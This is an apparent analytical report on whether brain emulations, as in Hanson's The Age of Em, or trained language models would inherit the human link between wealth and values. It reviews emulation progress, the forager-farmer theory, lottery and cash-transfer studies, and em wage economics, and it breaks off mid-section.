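# Brain emulations and trained AI models: which would inherit the human link between wealth and values?

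## Emulated brains, trained models, and why The Age of Em starts from emulation

*The Age of Em* is a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson about a future economy in which computer copies of human brains do almost all the work. Hanson calls such a copy an em, short for emulation. He expects ems to be numerous, hard-working and mostly poor. Much of what he forecasts about their attitudes depends on the idea that people's values shift with their wealth, and that the values of a copy would shift in the same way. Companies made today's AI by training it, largely on human writing, rather than by scanning brains.

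An emulated accountant who learns that her income has fallen by nine tenths will probably worry, spend less and work more, and over the years she may come to care about different things. She remembers her old salary and what she did with it, and her copied brain contains whatever makes a human brain respond to loss. A language model given the same news may also reply fittingly, even anxiously, because it learned from a huge number of sentences by people who had lost money. But nobody can tell from the reply whether the news changes what the model goes on to choose.

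In this report, an *economy-value link* is a regular effect of economic conditions on what people value. Ems would most obviously inherit the link through human psychology, which is copied along with the brain. A trained model doesn't inherit psychology this way, but it might absorb the link as culture from text, or competition among AI systems might select for something similar. Whether one of Hanson's forecasts holds for trained models therefore depends on which of these routes the forecast requires. To work that out, we first need to look at how people make the two kinds of mind.

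### What an em is

Hanson defines an em as a computer model of a particular human brain. The brain is scanned to record the features of its cells and the connections between them, and the model processes signals according to those features and connections. If the model is good enough, it responds to inputs much as the original person would, so someone could talk to it or persuade it to do a job. Because an em is software, it can run faster or slower than a human and exist in many copies. Hanson forecasts that cheap copying will push wages down to about what it costs to run an em.

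*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough recent account of the work involved in emulating a brain. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons, and sometimes switch particular neurons on or off to see what the others do. The next step destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

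The next step is to model each neuron as a small set of equations. In a common simple version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a voltage builds up as signals arrive, leaks away in between, and triggers a spike when it crosses a threshold. More detailed versions track the channels that let ions into and out of the cell. Many of the numbers in these equations can't be read from the wiring diagram, so modellers tune them until the model's activity matches the recordings.

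Running the model means feeding it sights, sounds and bodily signals, repeatedly computing every neuron's next state, and turning the output into movement or speech. The connections also have to change with experience, or the em could not learn.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a simulation matches the outputs of the original by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model would imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

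If the diarist was never poor, a pay cut of nine tenths is much like the missing memory. The comparison is somewhat unfair to commercial language models, which learn from the writing of millions of people, many of whom have been poor. But that writing first gives a model knowledge of how people respond to poverty, and it takes a further argument to show that the model has the response itself.

### How developers make a language model

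Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the actual next token had probability *p*, the error is −log *p*: about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model.

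A base model continues whatever text it gets in the voice of the apparent writer, whether the text is a landlord's letter or a bankrupt's diary. It has no settled character, so it is poorly suited to doing an employee's job.

Assistant training gives the model its character. Developers train the model on example conversations that show the behaviour they want. They also have people or other models compare answers to the same request, then adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. After this training, the model usually answers as one recognisable, helpful persona, whatever voices it learned from its earlier training text.

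Developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks. They give the model problems whose results a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests, and let it try each one many times. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed attempts less likely. The score is usually called a "reward", which can mislead in a discussion of wages because the score is a number used to update the model's weights. The model cannot save or spend it, and a low score does not deprive the model of anything.

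Nobody copies a brain to train an AI model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different despite the similar terminology, and the difference matters a good deal for values. An em would inherit the human response to wealth whether or not its makers wanted it to. A trained model can only get that response from its training text, the tastes of the people who shape the assistant, or whatever behavior succeeds at its training tasks.

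### Why Hanson starts from ems

Hanson begins by dividing human history into three eras according to how fast the economy grew. It doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and it has doubled roughly every 15 years since the industrial revolution. The economy doubled seven to ten times in each era.

The doubling times imply that farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 67-fold. If a new technology brought another jump in that range, the economy would double every three to twelve weeks. Hanson guesses that an em economy would double every month or so, perhaps faster. Ten doublings at that pace take less than a year, which fits his guess that the em era might last only a year or two of calendar time. A typical em, running at about a thousand times human speed, would experience that as a thousand years or more.

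Hanson calls such predictions fantastic and says they rest on a few data points which nobody understands well. There have been only two changeovers since humans appeared, which is too few to establish much of a trend. The trend also doesn't show which technology would produce the next jump. Any machine that could replace human workers wholesale might do it, and a trained model would serve as well as an em. Hanson has two separate reasons for choosing ems in particular.

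*The Age of Em* starts from emulation partly because of a forecast about timing. Hanson guessed that ems would be the first machines able to replace workers wholesale, that they would come within a century or so, and that other AI would take longer. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several. He argued that innovation mostly comes in many small steps, that intelligence consists of many tools, none of which is fully general, and that earlier AI booms had also produced demonstrations that amazed people at the time. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a large step, but he didn't think it was larger than the steps computer science had taken now and then for seventy years.

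Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) found the book's assumptions about human-level intelligence being hard to understand the most uncertain. The book's case for emulation relies heavily on them. Emulation appeals to someone who thinks that nobody will work out how intelligence operates for a long time, since a mechanism can be copied without being understood. Language models turned out to offer another way around the same ignorance, because their developers don't understand in any detail how the finished networks produce their answers either.

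Hanson's other reason for starting from emulation was that he wanted to forecast a strange future with ordinary social science, which ems allow because they are so similar to people. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said he wanted to show how much one can say about a concrete scenario by working it out carefully.

One example of Hanson's reasoning is a calculation that Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Mental fatigue lowers human performance by about 0.1% per minute, and rest restores it at about 1% per minute. A worker therefore needs to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day, in breaks not much more than an hour or two apart, and Hanson concludes that em employers will design many tasks to last about an hour. Every number in that argument comes from studies of humans. The argument applies to ems because an em's brain tires in the way the original did, but it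 doesn't apply to a language model, whose weights are the same after ten hours of work as before.

In his Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply to Alexander's review, Hanson also presents the book as expert on what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change, but he claims less expertise on how likely that is. The method depends on ems staying recognisably human. Hanson expects nearly all of them to fall near the range of human variation, but Alexander expected employers to edit them into something else fairly quickly.

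### How likely Hanson thought it was

Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations given his key assumptions, and at least 5% without taking them for granted. He quotes the 5% figure from the book in a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, "Why Age of Em Will Happen". Alexander's review, published in May 2016, quotes the same sentence with 10% instead of 5%, and the reason for the difference is unclear. If the book is no help where its assumptions fail, dividing 5% by 30% implies about a one-in-six chance that they hold, and using 10% implies about one in three. These estimates are rough because Hanson gave his percentages as minimums, but either one suggests he was not sure that ems would come next.

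In the later post he raised the unconditional figure to 80%, arguing from how old technologies survive new ones. Asphalt carries nearly all road traffic because it has one simple advantage over gravel almost everywhere. But cars never completely replaced walking, and steel never completely replaced wood, because people travel and build in too many different circumstances for one method to be best in all of them. Mental work is about as varied as anything people do, so one would expect human brains to keep a fair share of it long after software had taken the majority.

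Brain hardware hardly improves, while computer chips improve quickly. Emulation removes that handicap, since an em runs on the same chips as any other program. Hanson therefore expects that when ems arrive, they will take back many of the jobs that humans had recently lost to software. He adds that brain software is far more integrated than the modular software programmers write, which is quicker to build but also quicker to rot. He argues that artificial software would therefore need unrealistically large investments to match brains at what brains do best. He thinks the book's scenario would remain pretty relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income soon after their arrival.

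The unconditional 80% can be much higher than the conditional 30% because it measures something different, a share of future situations. The 30% is the chance that, within some number of economic doublings after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period in which ems earn more than some share of world income and the book is a useful guide. Hanson leaves both the number of doublings and the share of income open. The bet starts only when ems become that cheap, so if they never do, neither side collects.

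The post also weakens the old claim about timing. Ems no longer have to come first, as long as enough work is left for them when they arrive. Hanson saw one serious threat to this, which was that a single research team might find a few key insights and quickly build a system that does nearly every mental task better than anything else. He thought that scenario "pretty crazy", and his doubt about a single team has held up so far, since several companies have advanced more or less side by side. But his argument also needs artificial software to be a large collection of separate tools, each suited to a few jobs. Language models fit that description badly, because the same set of weights can draft a contract, debug a program and work through a proof. The more kinds of work one system covers, the less the variety of mental work protects brains from competition.

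### Emulation and trained models in late 2026

Brain emulation has made progress, nearly all of it in very small animals. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses, driving a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form a memory because its connections never change. In September a group including the Janelia research campus and Google released a map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, and within days people were posting virtual flies online that played video games and traded cryptocurrency. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents the map as a tool for studying a key model organism.

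The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had overtrained on a single track and made little use of its visual input.

He also explains that a wiring map gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another, but not the exact strength of a synapse, its delay, or the electrical properties of the cell. A well-known fly model from 2024 filled these gaps by giving every neuron identical properties and setting the strength of each connection to the synapse count, with a plus or minus sign, times one constant that the modellers found by trial and error. That was enough for some simple behaviours. Flies are a favourable case, however, because their wiring is much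 the same from one fly to the next and drives much of what they do. Learning plays a much larger role in the cortex of a mammal.

Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of a faithful copy. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a virtual animal with the connectome of a worm and the body of a fly. An artificial neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, translates the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The animal walks very realistically but is biologically meaningless. Similarly, if engineers filled the gaps in a human emulation with a trained component, the em might talk and work like the original person while its reaction to being poor came from the component.

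Emulations of larger brains are a long way off. The biggest dense map of a mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues report covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex and contains about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The biggest human map also covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, even in a worm with about 300 neurons. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

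Cost is one obstacle to emulating a human brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) recounts a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading would add $7–21 billion. Better software has since cut proofreading costs considerably. Even so, at the $100 per neuron that recent work on zebrafish larvae has cost, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the emulation would take about one to three petabytes of memory and ten billion billion operations a second. Memory and the links between chips are bigger obstacles than processing speed. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, which is at the optimistic end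 of estimates in the field. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) expected a complete solution through biophysically detailed simulation to be "many years out".

Language models, meanwhile, are ordinary commercial products already used for a wide range of office work. They write software, prove theorems and carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. Brain emulation has only reached a fly that can't remember anything. Language models have not replaced human workers wholesale, so strictly speaking the race that Hanson described is still open, but AI would have to stall for a very long time for emulation to win.

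The argument from method is no weaker if trained models come first. If ems are close copies of people, then what economists and psychologists have learned about people applies to them, whether they arrive in 2030 or 2080. The success of language models is no evidence against that, but it does affect the chance that anyone will ever need the conclusion. Hanson worked out what happens if cheap ems are the *next* great change. Ems that arrived later would enter an economy full of trained models, some of them probably cheaper to run than an em. They might take jobs back, as he expects, or there might be no work left that a copied brain did better.

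Some people who still care about emulation no longer assume it will come before other advanced AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, is about whether ems could arrive in time to reduce the risks from other AI, including by scaling up human thinking that people trust. Trained models may speed up emulation, since AI tracing of neurons is one of the main reasons brain maps have become cheaper. For now, trained models are the only artificial workers whose response to poverty anyone can test. Studies of human fatigue, thrift or ambition apply to them only if somebody can show how the models acquired the human trait.

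## Does wealth change what people value? The human case

An em can only inherit a link between wealth and values if humans have one to pass on. On average, people in rich countries hold different values from people in poor ones. They are more accepting of divorce and homosexuality, less religious, less deferential, and keener on leisure. But rich countries also have more schools and fewer epidemics, so wealth itself may not cause the difference. Even if it does, people might learn the response to wealth from each other, in which case there is no special reason to expect it in ems rather than in trained AI models.

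### Hanson's forager-farmer theory

Hanson's explanation starts with hunter-gatherers, who for most of human existence lived in bands of roughly 20 to 50 people. According to *The Age of Em*, these bands enforced norms against open dominance, violence, bragging and hoarding the meat of large animals. If somebody broke a norm, the band talked it over and could scold, shun, exile or kill the offender. Hanson thinks humans evolved to find this way of life natural. The attitudes that go with it, which he calls forager values, include a love of travel and art, short working hours, sexual tolerance, sharing, and an equal voice in group decisions.

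About ten thousand years ago, farming began to require nearly the opposite. Farmers had to stay in one place, work long hours at dull jobs, respect property, obey rulers and fight wars. Genes have little time to change much in ten thousand years, so Hanson attributes most of the shift to culture. Farming societies pressed people harder to conform and developed religions with powerful gods who punished wrongdoing. The result was what he calls farmer values, such as self-control, hard work, honour, piety, marital fidelity and acceptance of one's place. In his Overcoming Bias post *Two Types of People*, he matches the two lists to today's liberals and conservatives, and to the difference between rich and poor nations.

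Then industry made people rich. The old pressures weakened, and attitudes moved back toward what had always felt natural. Hanson makes a large exception for school and work, where modern people accept more orders and ranking than most farmers would have. He explains that they would lose their industrial incomes if they refused. That's plausible, but it also means that the theory can accommodate one of the biggest modern changes even when it goes against the predicted direction.

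Hanson himself identified the theory's main weakness in an early post on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that it had a "gaping hole", because it is far from obvious why the pressures that turned people into farmers should weaken with wealth. A rich farmer could have used the money to live even more by farmer values, with stricter schooling and more prayer.

His answer, in a follow-up post on Overcoming Bias, was fear. He argued that threats of exile or divine punishment work well on people who live close to death, but badly on people with plenty of food. As evidence, he cited many studies in which people clung harder to their culture's norms after psychologists reminded them of their own death. He also cited a 2008 study which found that people who react more strongly to sudden noises and threatening pictures hold more conservative views.

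Neither line of evidence has replicated well. Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated a classic death-reminder experiment in 21 laboratories and found no effect. Bakker and colleagues (2020) repeated the threat study with a much larger sample and found that conservatives and liberals react about equally. A lifetime on the edge of famine is very different from ten minutes of writing about death in a laboratory, so fear may still have shaped farmers' values, but there is now little direct evidence that it did.

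In 2017 Hanson revised the theory in another post on Overcoming Bias. In this version, foragers settled things by open discussion when life was safe. When famine, a hostile band or a local bully threatened them, they fell back on personal allies, toughness and demands for loyalty. Everybody tends to move toward discussion as the world gets richer and safer, but good talkers and less fearful people switch sooner.

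The revision affects what a copied brain would carry. In the 2010 version, genes supply a fixed taste for forager life and the fear that lets society override it, and how well the override works varies with wealth. In the 2017 version, each person has an internal switch that responds directly to plenty and danger. An em would keep this switch wherever it lived. Under the 2010 version, it would keep the taste and the fear, but its values would also depend on which norms its society was trying to enforce.

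Hanson tested the reversion idea in his 2026 Overcoming Bias post *Staying Like Foragers*. He asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to score each change as toward foragers, toward farmers or neither. Of the changes from 1926 to 2026 that the models could classify, 89% went toward foragers. The figures were 59% and 65% for the two centuries before that, and 37% for 1400–1726.

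The pattern fits the theory, but the test is weak. The same models picked the changes and scored them, and their training data probably included much writing that links "modern" with "egalitarian". More basically, even if values moved toward forager ways as the West got rich, wealth might not have caused the shift. Hanson himself also cites better communications and more education to explain the last century.

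### Showing off in times of plenty

Hanson also argues that foragers evolved to show off more when times were good, because that won them allies who would be useful when times turned bad. They showed off through art, stories, conversation and care for the sick, mostly without realising it. Modern people inherited these habits and have far more to spend on them. *The Age of Em* notes that American spending on education rose from 2% of GDP in 1900 to 8%, and spending on medicine from 4% in 1930 to 18%. Hanson thinks such spending is partly for show.

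Yet people can change what they buy without changing what they value. Someone who already has a house and two cars may well prefer another year of life to a third car, and might have said the same when poor if asked. Hall and Jones (2007) showed in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* that the share of spending that goes to health can rise in this way even when tastes are stable. So the spending figures are weak evidence for an evolved taste for display.

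In a later variant, the Overcoming Bias post *Morally Full Of Ourselves*, Hanson suggests that people judge their rank partly by their absolute wealth. That would have been a reasonable guide in a forager band. Today it would lead nearly everyone in a rich country to feel and act like minor nobility, travelling, planning for the long term, having few children and telling distant strangers how to live. This would explain moral activism better than forager reversion does, since foragers mostly policed their own band.

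These claims about status depend more clearly on the human brain than the 2010 theory does. If people evolved an urge to show off, or a habit of treating wealth as a sign of rank, they don't have to learn it from their society.

### What could carry the link

A carrier is whatever passes the link between an economy and people's values on to new minds. There are three candidates. Inherited psychology consists of the mental traits people are born with, including any tendency to respond to plenty. Learned culture is what they pick up from parents, teachers, friends and books. In selection among competing groups, communities whose values suit the economy grow or win, while others shrink or die out.

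Suppose income per person in a country rises from $2,000 to $20,000 in fifty years. That takes growth of about 4.7% a year, which South Korea exceeded after 1960. A grandmother who grew up hungry has a grandson who has never missed a meal. In surveys, the country's people are less religious and more tolerant than they were fifty years earlier.

Two generations are too few for genes to change much, so if the link between wealth and values comes from inherited psychology, the grandmother and her grandson were born with much the same way of responding to wealth. If that response depends on present circumstances, the grandmother should also have mellowed within a few years of getting richer, and an economic crash should reverse the change about as quickly. But childhood might set the response for good. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued from the 1970s onward that people's basic priorities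 largely reflect how secure they were when growing up. In that case, the grandmother stays much as she was, and the country's values change as her generation dies.

Learned culture can change faster or slower than income. A young man may get his views from foreign films before his family has any money, or a village priest may keep traditional values in place for decades after everybody has a car. If people learn their values from the culture around them, a shepherd who stays poor while his country grows rich should change along with his neighbours, and somebody who gets rich alone in a poor village should change little.

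Selection among groups is much slower, at least when it works through births. If a tenth of the population belongs to communities with the new values, and these communities raise 20% more children per generation than the rest, their share grows to about 14% after two generations. It reaches half after about twelve generations, or three hundred years. A group can spread its values faster by winning a war or by being copied by others, though copying is itself a form of learning.

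Hanson broadly agrees about the speeds. His Overcoming Bias post *Forage vs Farm Future* argues that industry is too recent for much genetic selection and has left only limited time for cultural selection. More recently he has argued, in a passage that a reader quotes on Overcoming Bias, that cultures hardly ever die any more and that differences in fertility take centuries to have their effect. So selection can't explain most of what happened between the grandmother and the grandson. (Whether it could work faster on software is a different matter, since nobody has to wait for software to grow up.)

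That leaves inherited psychology and learned culture. Making random individuals richer without changing their society would distinguish some of the possibilities fairly cleanly. If a built-in response to one's own present wealth matters much, these individuals' values should change.

### Countries and individuals

The World Values Survey has polled people in about a hundred countries on religion, family, work, politics and trust since 1981. Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers to place countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. Rich countries tend to score high on both, so Hanson's rich-poor axis runs roughly along the map's diagonal. His second axis, at right angles to the first, runs from small-family values, as in the United States, to community values, as in Russia.

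National wealth is strongly associated with people's values, but there are exceptions. Kuwait and Qatar are very rich and still quite traditional. They grew rich from oil without the usual century of factory and office work, which suggests that such work caused some of the change in other countries. Inglehart and Baker (2000) also found that a country's religious history, whether Protestant, Orthodox or Confucian, still affects its values after adjusting for income.

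Another finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that poverty makes people conform. In *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale*, Rigoli (2025) compared the spread of values within countries, using 339 combinations of country and survey wave, and found that poor countries were more divided than rich ones in at least one domain. If hunger and fear push everyone toward the same farmer values, poor countries should be less divided. Perhaps they contain a rich elite that has already abandoned those values, but then values should follow income within each country.

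Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan objected in a 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em* that there is "near-zero correlation between income and conservatism", and that rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had just cited strong correlations between the wealth and the culture of nations, and had explained in some detail which kind of conservatism he meant. Caplan answered on Econlib that Hanson was still using "conservatism" in an unusual sense that would confuse readers.

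They were partly arguing about different things. A pattern can be strong between countries but weak or nearly absent between people in the same country. Rich and poor Swedes have the same laws, hospitals, television and police, and any of these might affect their values more than their personal wealth does. *The Age of Em* also denies that being rich is the main reason individuals are liberal.

Still, Caplan's objection is stronger than Hanson's reply allows. If wealth changes values by relieving a person's own fear, then within any one country the people with least to fear should be noticeably more forager-like. They are somewhat more forager-like on social questions, but they lean the other way on sharing, which is about as central to forager life as anything.

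### Lottery wins and free money

Comparing rich and poor people can't show whether wealth changes their politics, because upbringing and temperament affect both income and politics. Lotteries come closer to an experiment. *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (Powdthavee and Oswald, 2014) used a British survey that recorded the same people's party preferences every year and, from 1997, their lottery winnings. The study compared each winner's preferences between years with larger and smaller winnings, which removes the effect of anything about a person that stays fixed.

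The survey included 541 wins of £500 or more, by 422 people. Powdthavee and Oswald scored party support from 1 (very strong for Labour) to 7 (very strong for the Conservatives). A win of that size moved people about 0.13 points to the right, less than a tenth of the standard deviation. Among people who hadn't favoured the Conservatives the year before, nearly 18% of these winners switched to them, compared with 13% of those who had won nothing. Winners also became more inclined to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the country's wealth.

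A known weakness of the study is that nobody recorded how many tickets people bought. Being Conservative did not predict bigger winnings the following year, so politics probably wasn't driving the wins. But £500 is too little to make anyone rich, and most of the effect came from men, which Powdthavee and Oswald could not explain.

They interpret the result as self-interest, and model a voter who has income *y*, faces a tax rate *t* that pays for public services, and keeps *c* = *y*(1 − *t*) to spend. A richer voter loses more pounds to any given tax rate, but also misses each pound less. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, *R* = −*c* *u*″(*c*)/*u*′(*c*), which measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as spending rises. Richer voters want lower taxes if *R* is below 1, and higher taxes if it is above 1. The British result fits the first case, although a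 footnote in the paper has it the wrong way round. In both cases the voter's preferences stay the same and only the income changes, so a shift to the right after a win needn't be a change in values.

Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues studied far larger prizes in *Pocketbook Politics*. They surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players who had won $277 million between them, an average of about $82,000, and compared players who had had the same chance of winning. The big winners became more hostile to taxes on wealth, real estate and inheritance. Their other political views leaned slightly right, though not by enough to rule out chance. The researchers found no evidence that the money changed anyone's moral values or strengthened their belief in hard work. This is about as direct a test of Hanson's idea as anyone has run on individuals, and it showed no drift toward forager attitudes.

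An American experiment tried the same thing with people who had much less to begin with. In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, a non-profit gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 $50 a month. Political preferences mostly did not change. There was some evidence that the larger payments led people to see work as *more* important, which is a shift toward farmer values. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* adds that these people felt slightly warmer toward other racial groups, by about two points on a 100-point scale, and also toward their own. The researchers attributed this to better mood.

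Hanson could reasonably reply that everyone in these studies lived in a rich country, and a Swede who wins the lottery wasn't afraid of starving beforehand. If fear stops affecting values at a fairly modest income, the money came too late to change them. A fairer test would give a secure income to families close to famine and measure their values ten years later. But values also differ between moderately rich and very rich countries, where hardly anyone fears starvation, so fear of death can't explain that part of the gap.

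### Does scarcity change how people think?

Psychologists have also looked for a faster effect by making people poor inside a game. In *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* (2012), Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir randomly gave players large or small budgets. In one game, players fired blueberries at targets with a slingshot. "Rich" players had fifteen shots a round and "poor" players had three, and some players could borrow shots from later rounds at steep interest. The poor players aimed more carefully, but they borrowed too much and did worse overall when they could borrow than when they couldn't. In a word-guessing game, players with few guesses did worse on an attention test afterwards, which suggests that scarcity may have tired them out.

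The borrowing result has held up. When Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated their own studies with larger samples in 2019, they found it again, but not the mental fatigue. O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) started from the papers that cited the 2012 article, picked 20 studies and reran them. These studies covered the effects of scarcity on things such as pain, materialism and how people divide resources. Some effects replicated strongly, while others did not replicate at all.

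Having too little of something probably narrows anyone's attention to the next round. That effect may well be inherited, but it is very different from valuing religion or obedience. A player who overborrows blueberries for ten minutes hasn't come to value different things, and nobody has shown that years of real poverty turn narrowed attention into changed values.

### Morris and Baumard

The historian Ian Morris covers the same three eras as Hanson in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), but concludes instead that values follow from how a society gets its energy. Counting both food and fuel, foragers capture perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 kilocalories per person per day, farmers up to about 30,000, and Americans today more than 200,000. Each level favours a certain kind of society. Farming on any scale needs landlords, kings and forced labour, so farming societies that accepted hierarchy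 outgrew those that didn't. An industrial economy needs educated, mobile workers and many customers, so it favours societies that treat people more equally.

Morris assumes that everyone inherits a basic concern for things like fairness and loyalty. But how people interpret fairness changes, and selection among societies causes much of that change. He thinks modern liberal values are useful to industrial societies, while Hanson thinks they are mostly an indulgence that wealth permits and will eventually harm the societies that hold them. Attitudes to violence help to compare the two accounts. Morris thinks foragers tolerated a fair amount of violence and modern people tolerate very little. If he is right about foragers, the modern horror of violence can't be a return to their attitudes.

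The psychologist Nicolas Baumard attributes much more of the link to the brain. In *Psychological Origins of the Industrial Revolution* (2019), he argues that humans evolved to adjust their preferences to local conditions. It makes sense to take what one can get now when food is scarce and death comes early, but people become more patient, trusting and curious when life is comfortable. England was unusually affluent by 1700, and Baumard thinks this made its people more inventive, and that affluence therefore helped cause the industrial revolution as well as resulting from it.

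Baumard's theory and Hanson's make opposite predictions about patience. Hanson counts planning ahead and self-control among the farmer values, which society had to force on people and which should therefore fade with wealth. Baumard's theory predicts that both should grow as people get richer. (Hanson's claim about status agrees with Baumard here, since people who feel important also plan for the long term.) They also disagree about religion. Baumard and colleagues (2015) found that moralising religions appeared in Eurasia around 500–300 BC in the places that had become most affluent. In Hanson's account, fear and poverty gave such religions their hold on farmers.

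If Baumard is right, a faithful copy of a human brain would include the whole system that adjusts values to wealth. But his evidence is mostly historical, and history offers few independent cases. He also relies on life history theory, which biologists developed largely to explain why mice breed fast and elephants slowly. Stearns and Rodrigues (2020) doubt that psychologists can apply it so freely to differences between people.

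### How much of the link people inherit

All these theories assume that people, rich or poor, are born with certain traits, such as a fear of death and exclusion, a desire for status, and a readiness to copy others. An em would have all of them. It is much less clear that people are born with anything that changes their values as their wealth changes.

Evolution can produce responses of that kind. *The Age of Em* mentions that many animals, and human foragers, help each other more when food is unreliable. But a reader on Overcoming Bias quotes Hanson's rule of thumb that, because genes change much more slowly than culture, they probably contribute more to the stable parts of behaviour, while culture contributes more to the parts that vary with context. By that rule, a link between the economy and values would be mostly cultural, since it varies with context by definition.

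The experiments support the same conclusion. Adults who get richer while their society stays the same change their views on taxes but little else, and anyone who wanted to keep their money might do that, human or not. A built-in response to present wealth therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap in values between rich and poor countries. A response fixed permanently in childhood could explain much more, but nobody has managed to separate it from culture, because children who grow up with plenty nearly always grow up among people who also have plenty. If the response is fixed in childhood, an emulation of a brain scanned at age forty would keep it unchanged in any later economy.

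## Wages that fall to the cost of running a copy

Ems will show how a copied brain responds to poverty only if they are poor. Hanson expects nearly all of them to be, based on supply and demand rather than his theory of foragers and farmers. The argument predates *The Age of Em* by more than twenty years.

### From a lawyer's salary to $2.50 an hour

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy would start without her possessions or her job, but it would have her skills, so it could earn a lawyer's pay almost at once. It could even start out in debt for its own hardware and easily repay the loan from that pay. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage drops to the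 lowest she would accept. By then a large share of contract lawyers are copies of her, and many of the others have lost their jobs, although more contract lawyers are working than before.

The other lawyers can't prevent this by refusing to copy themselves. A few willing ones are enough, unless they agree to keep the wage up.

In an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson described the wage that results as the sum of three costs. As a formula:

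*w* = *h* + *T*/(*N* × *L*) + *m*

Here *h* is the cost of the em's hardware per hour of work, including energy and cooling. *T* is the cost of training one em for the job, *N* is the number of copies that share this cost, and *L* is the number of hours each copy works. The last term, *m*, is the extra pay needed to get a second capable em to compete for the job. This margin is needed because, once someone has paid for the training, running another copy costs only *h*. Two rivals who had both paid for training might undercut each other until neither recovered the money, so nobody who expected this would train the second em.

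Some invented numbers show how the formula works. Human lawyers earn $60 an hour. An em's hardware costs $1 for every hour it runs, and the em works 12 hours in 24, so *h* is $2. Training costs $500,000, each copy works 10,000 hours, and *m* is 45 cents. A single copy would have to charge $52.45 an hour to cover these costs. Ten copies sharing the training cost could charge $7.45 an hour each, and a thousand could charge $2.50.

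At $60 an hour, each of the thousand copies brings in $57.50 an hour more than it costs to run. People will therefore keep making copies, and each new one makes legal work a little less scarce. If clients keep spending the same total on contracts, the wage falls to $2.50 once they buy 24 times as many hours. No human lawyer could live on that, so humans would need savings, property or charity.

In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson points out that the most skilled ems can be just as plentiful as any others. Most of the extra pay for being clever, healthy or good-looking would therefore disappear, leaving only pay differences that reflect training costs. Employers who now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more of them, and fewer janitors.

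Hanson's 1994 paper gives two possible floors for the wage. The wage might stop falling when almost no capable em thinks a copy's life is worth living at that pay, because copying would then stop. Otherwise the wage falls to subsistence, where any further cut in an em's living standard would reduce its output so much that it couldn't afford even the lower standard. Hanson expected the wage to fall below the first floor quickly, since the ems willing to work for the least would soon make up most of the population.

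### Limits and taxes on copying

Governments might not allow all this. Suppose that one of them caps em legal work so that total hours can only triple, or else puts a $5 tax on every hour an em works. With the same invented numbers, and clients who still spend the same total, the results are:

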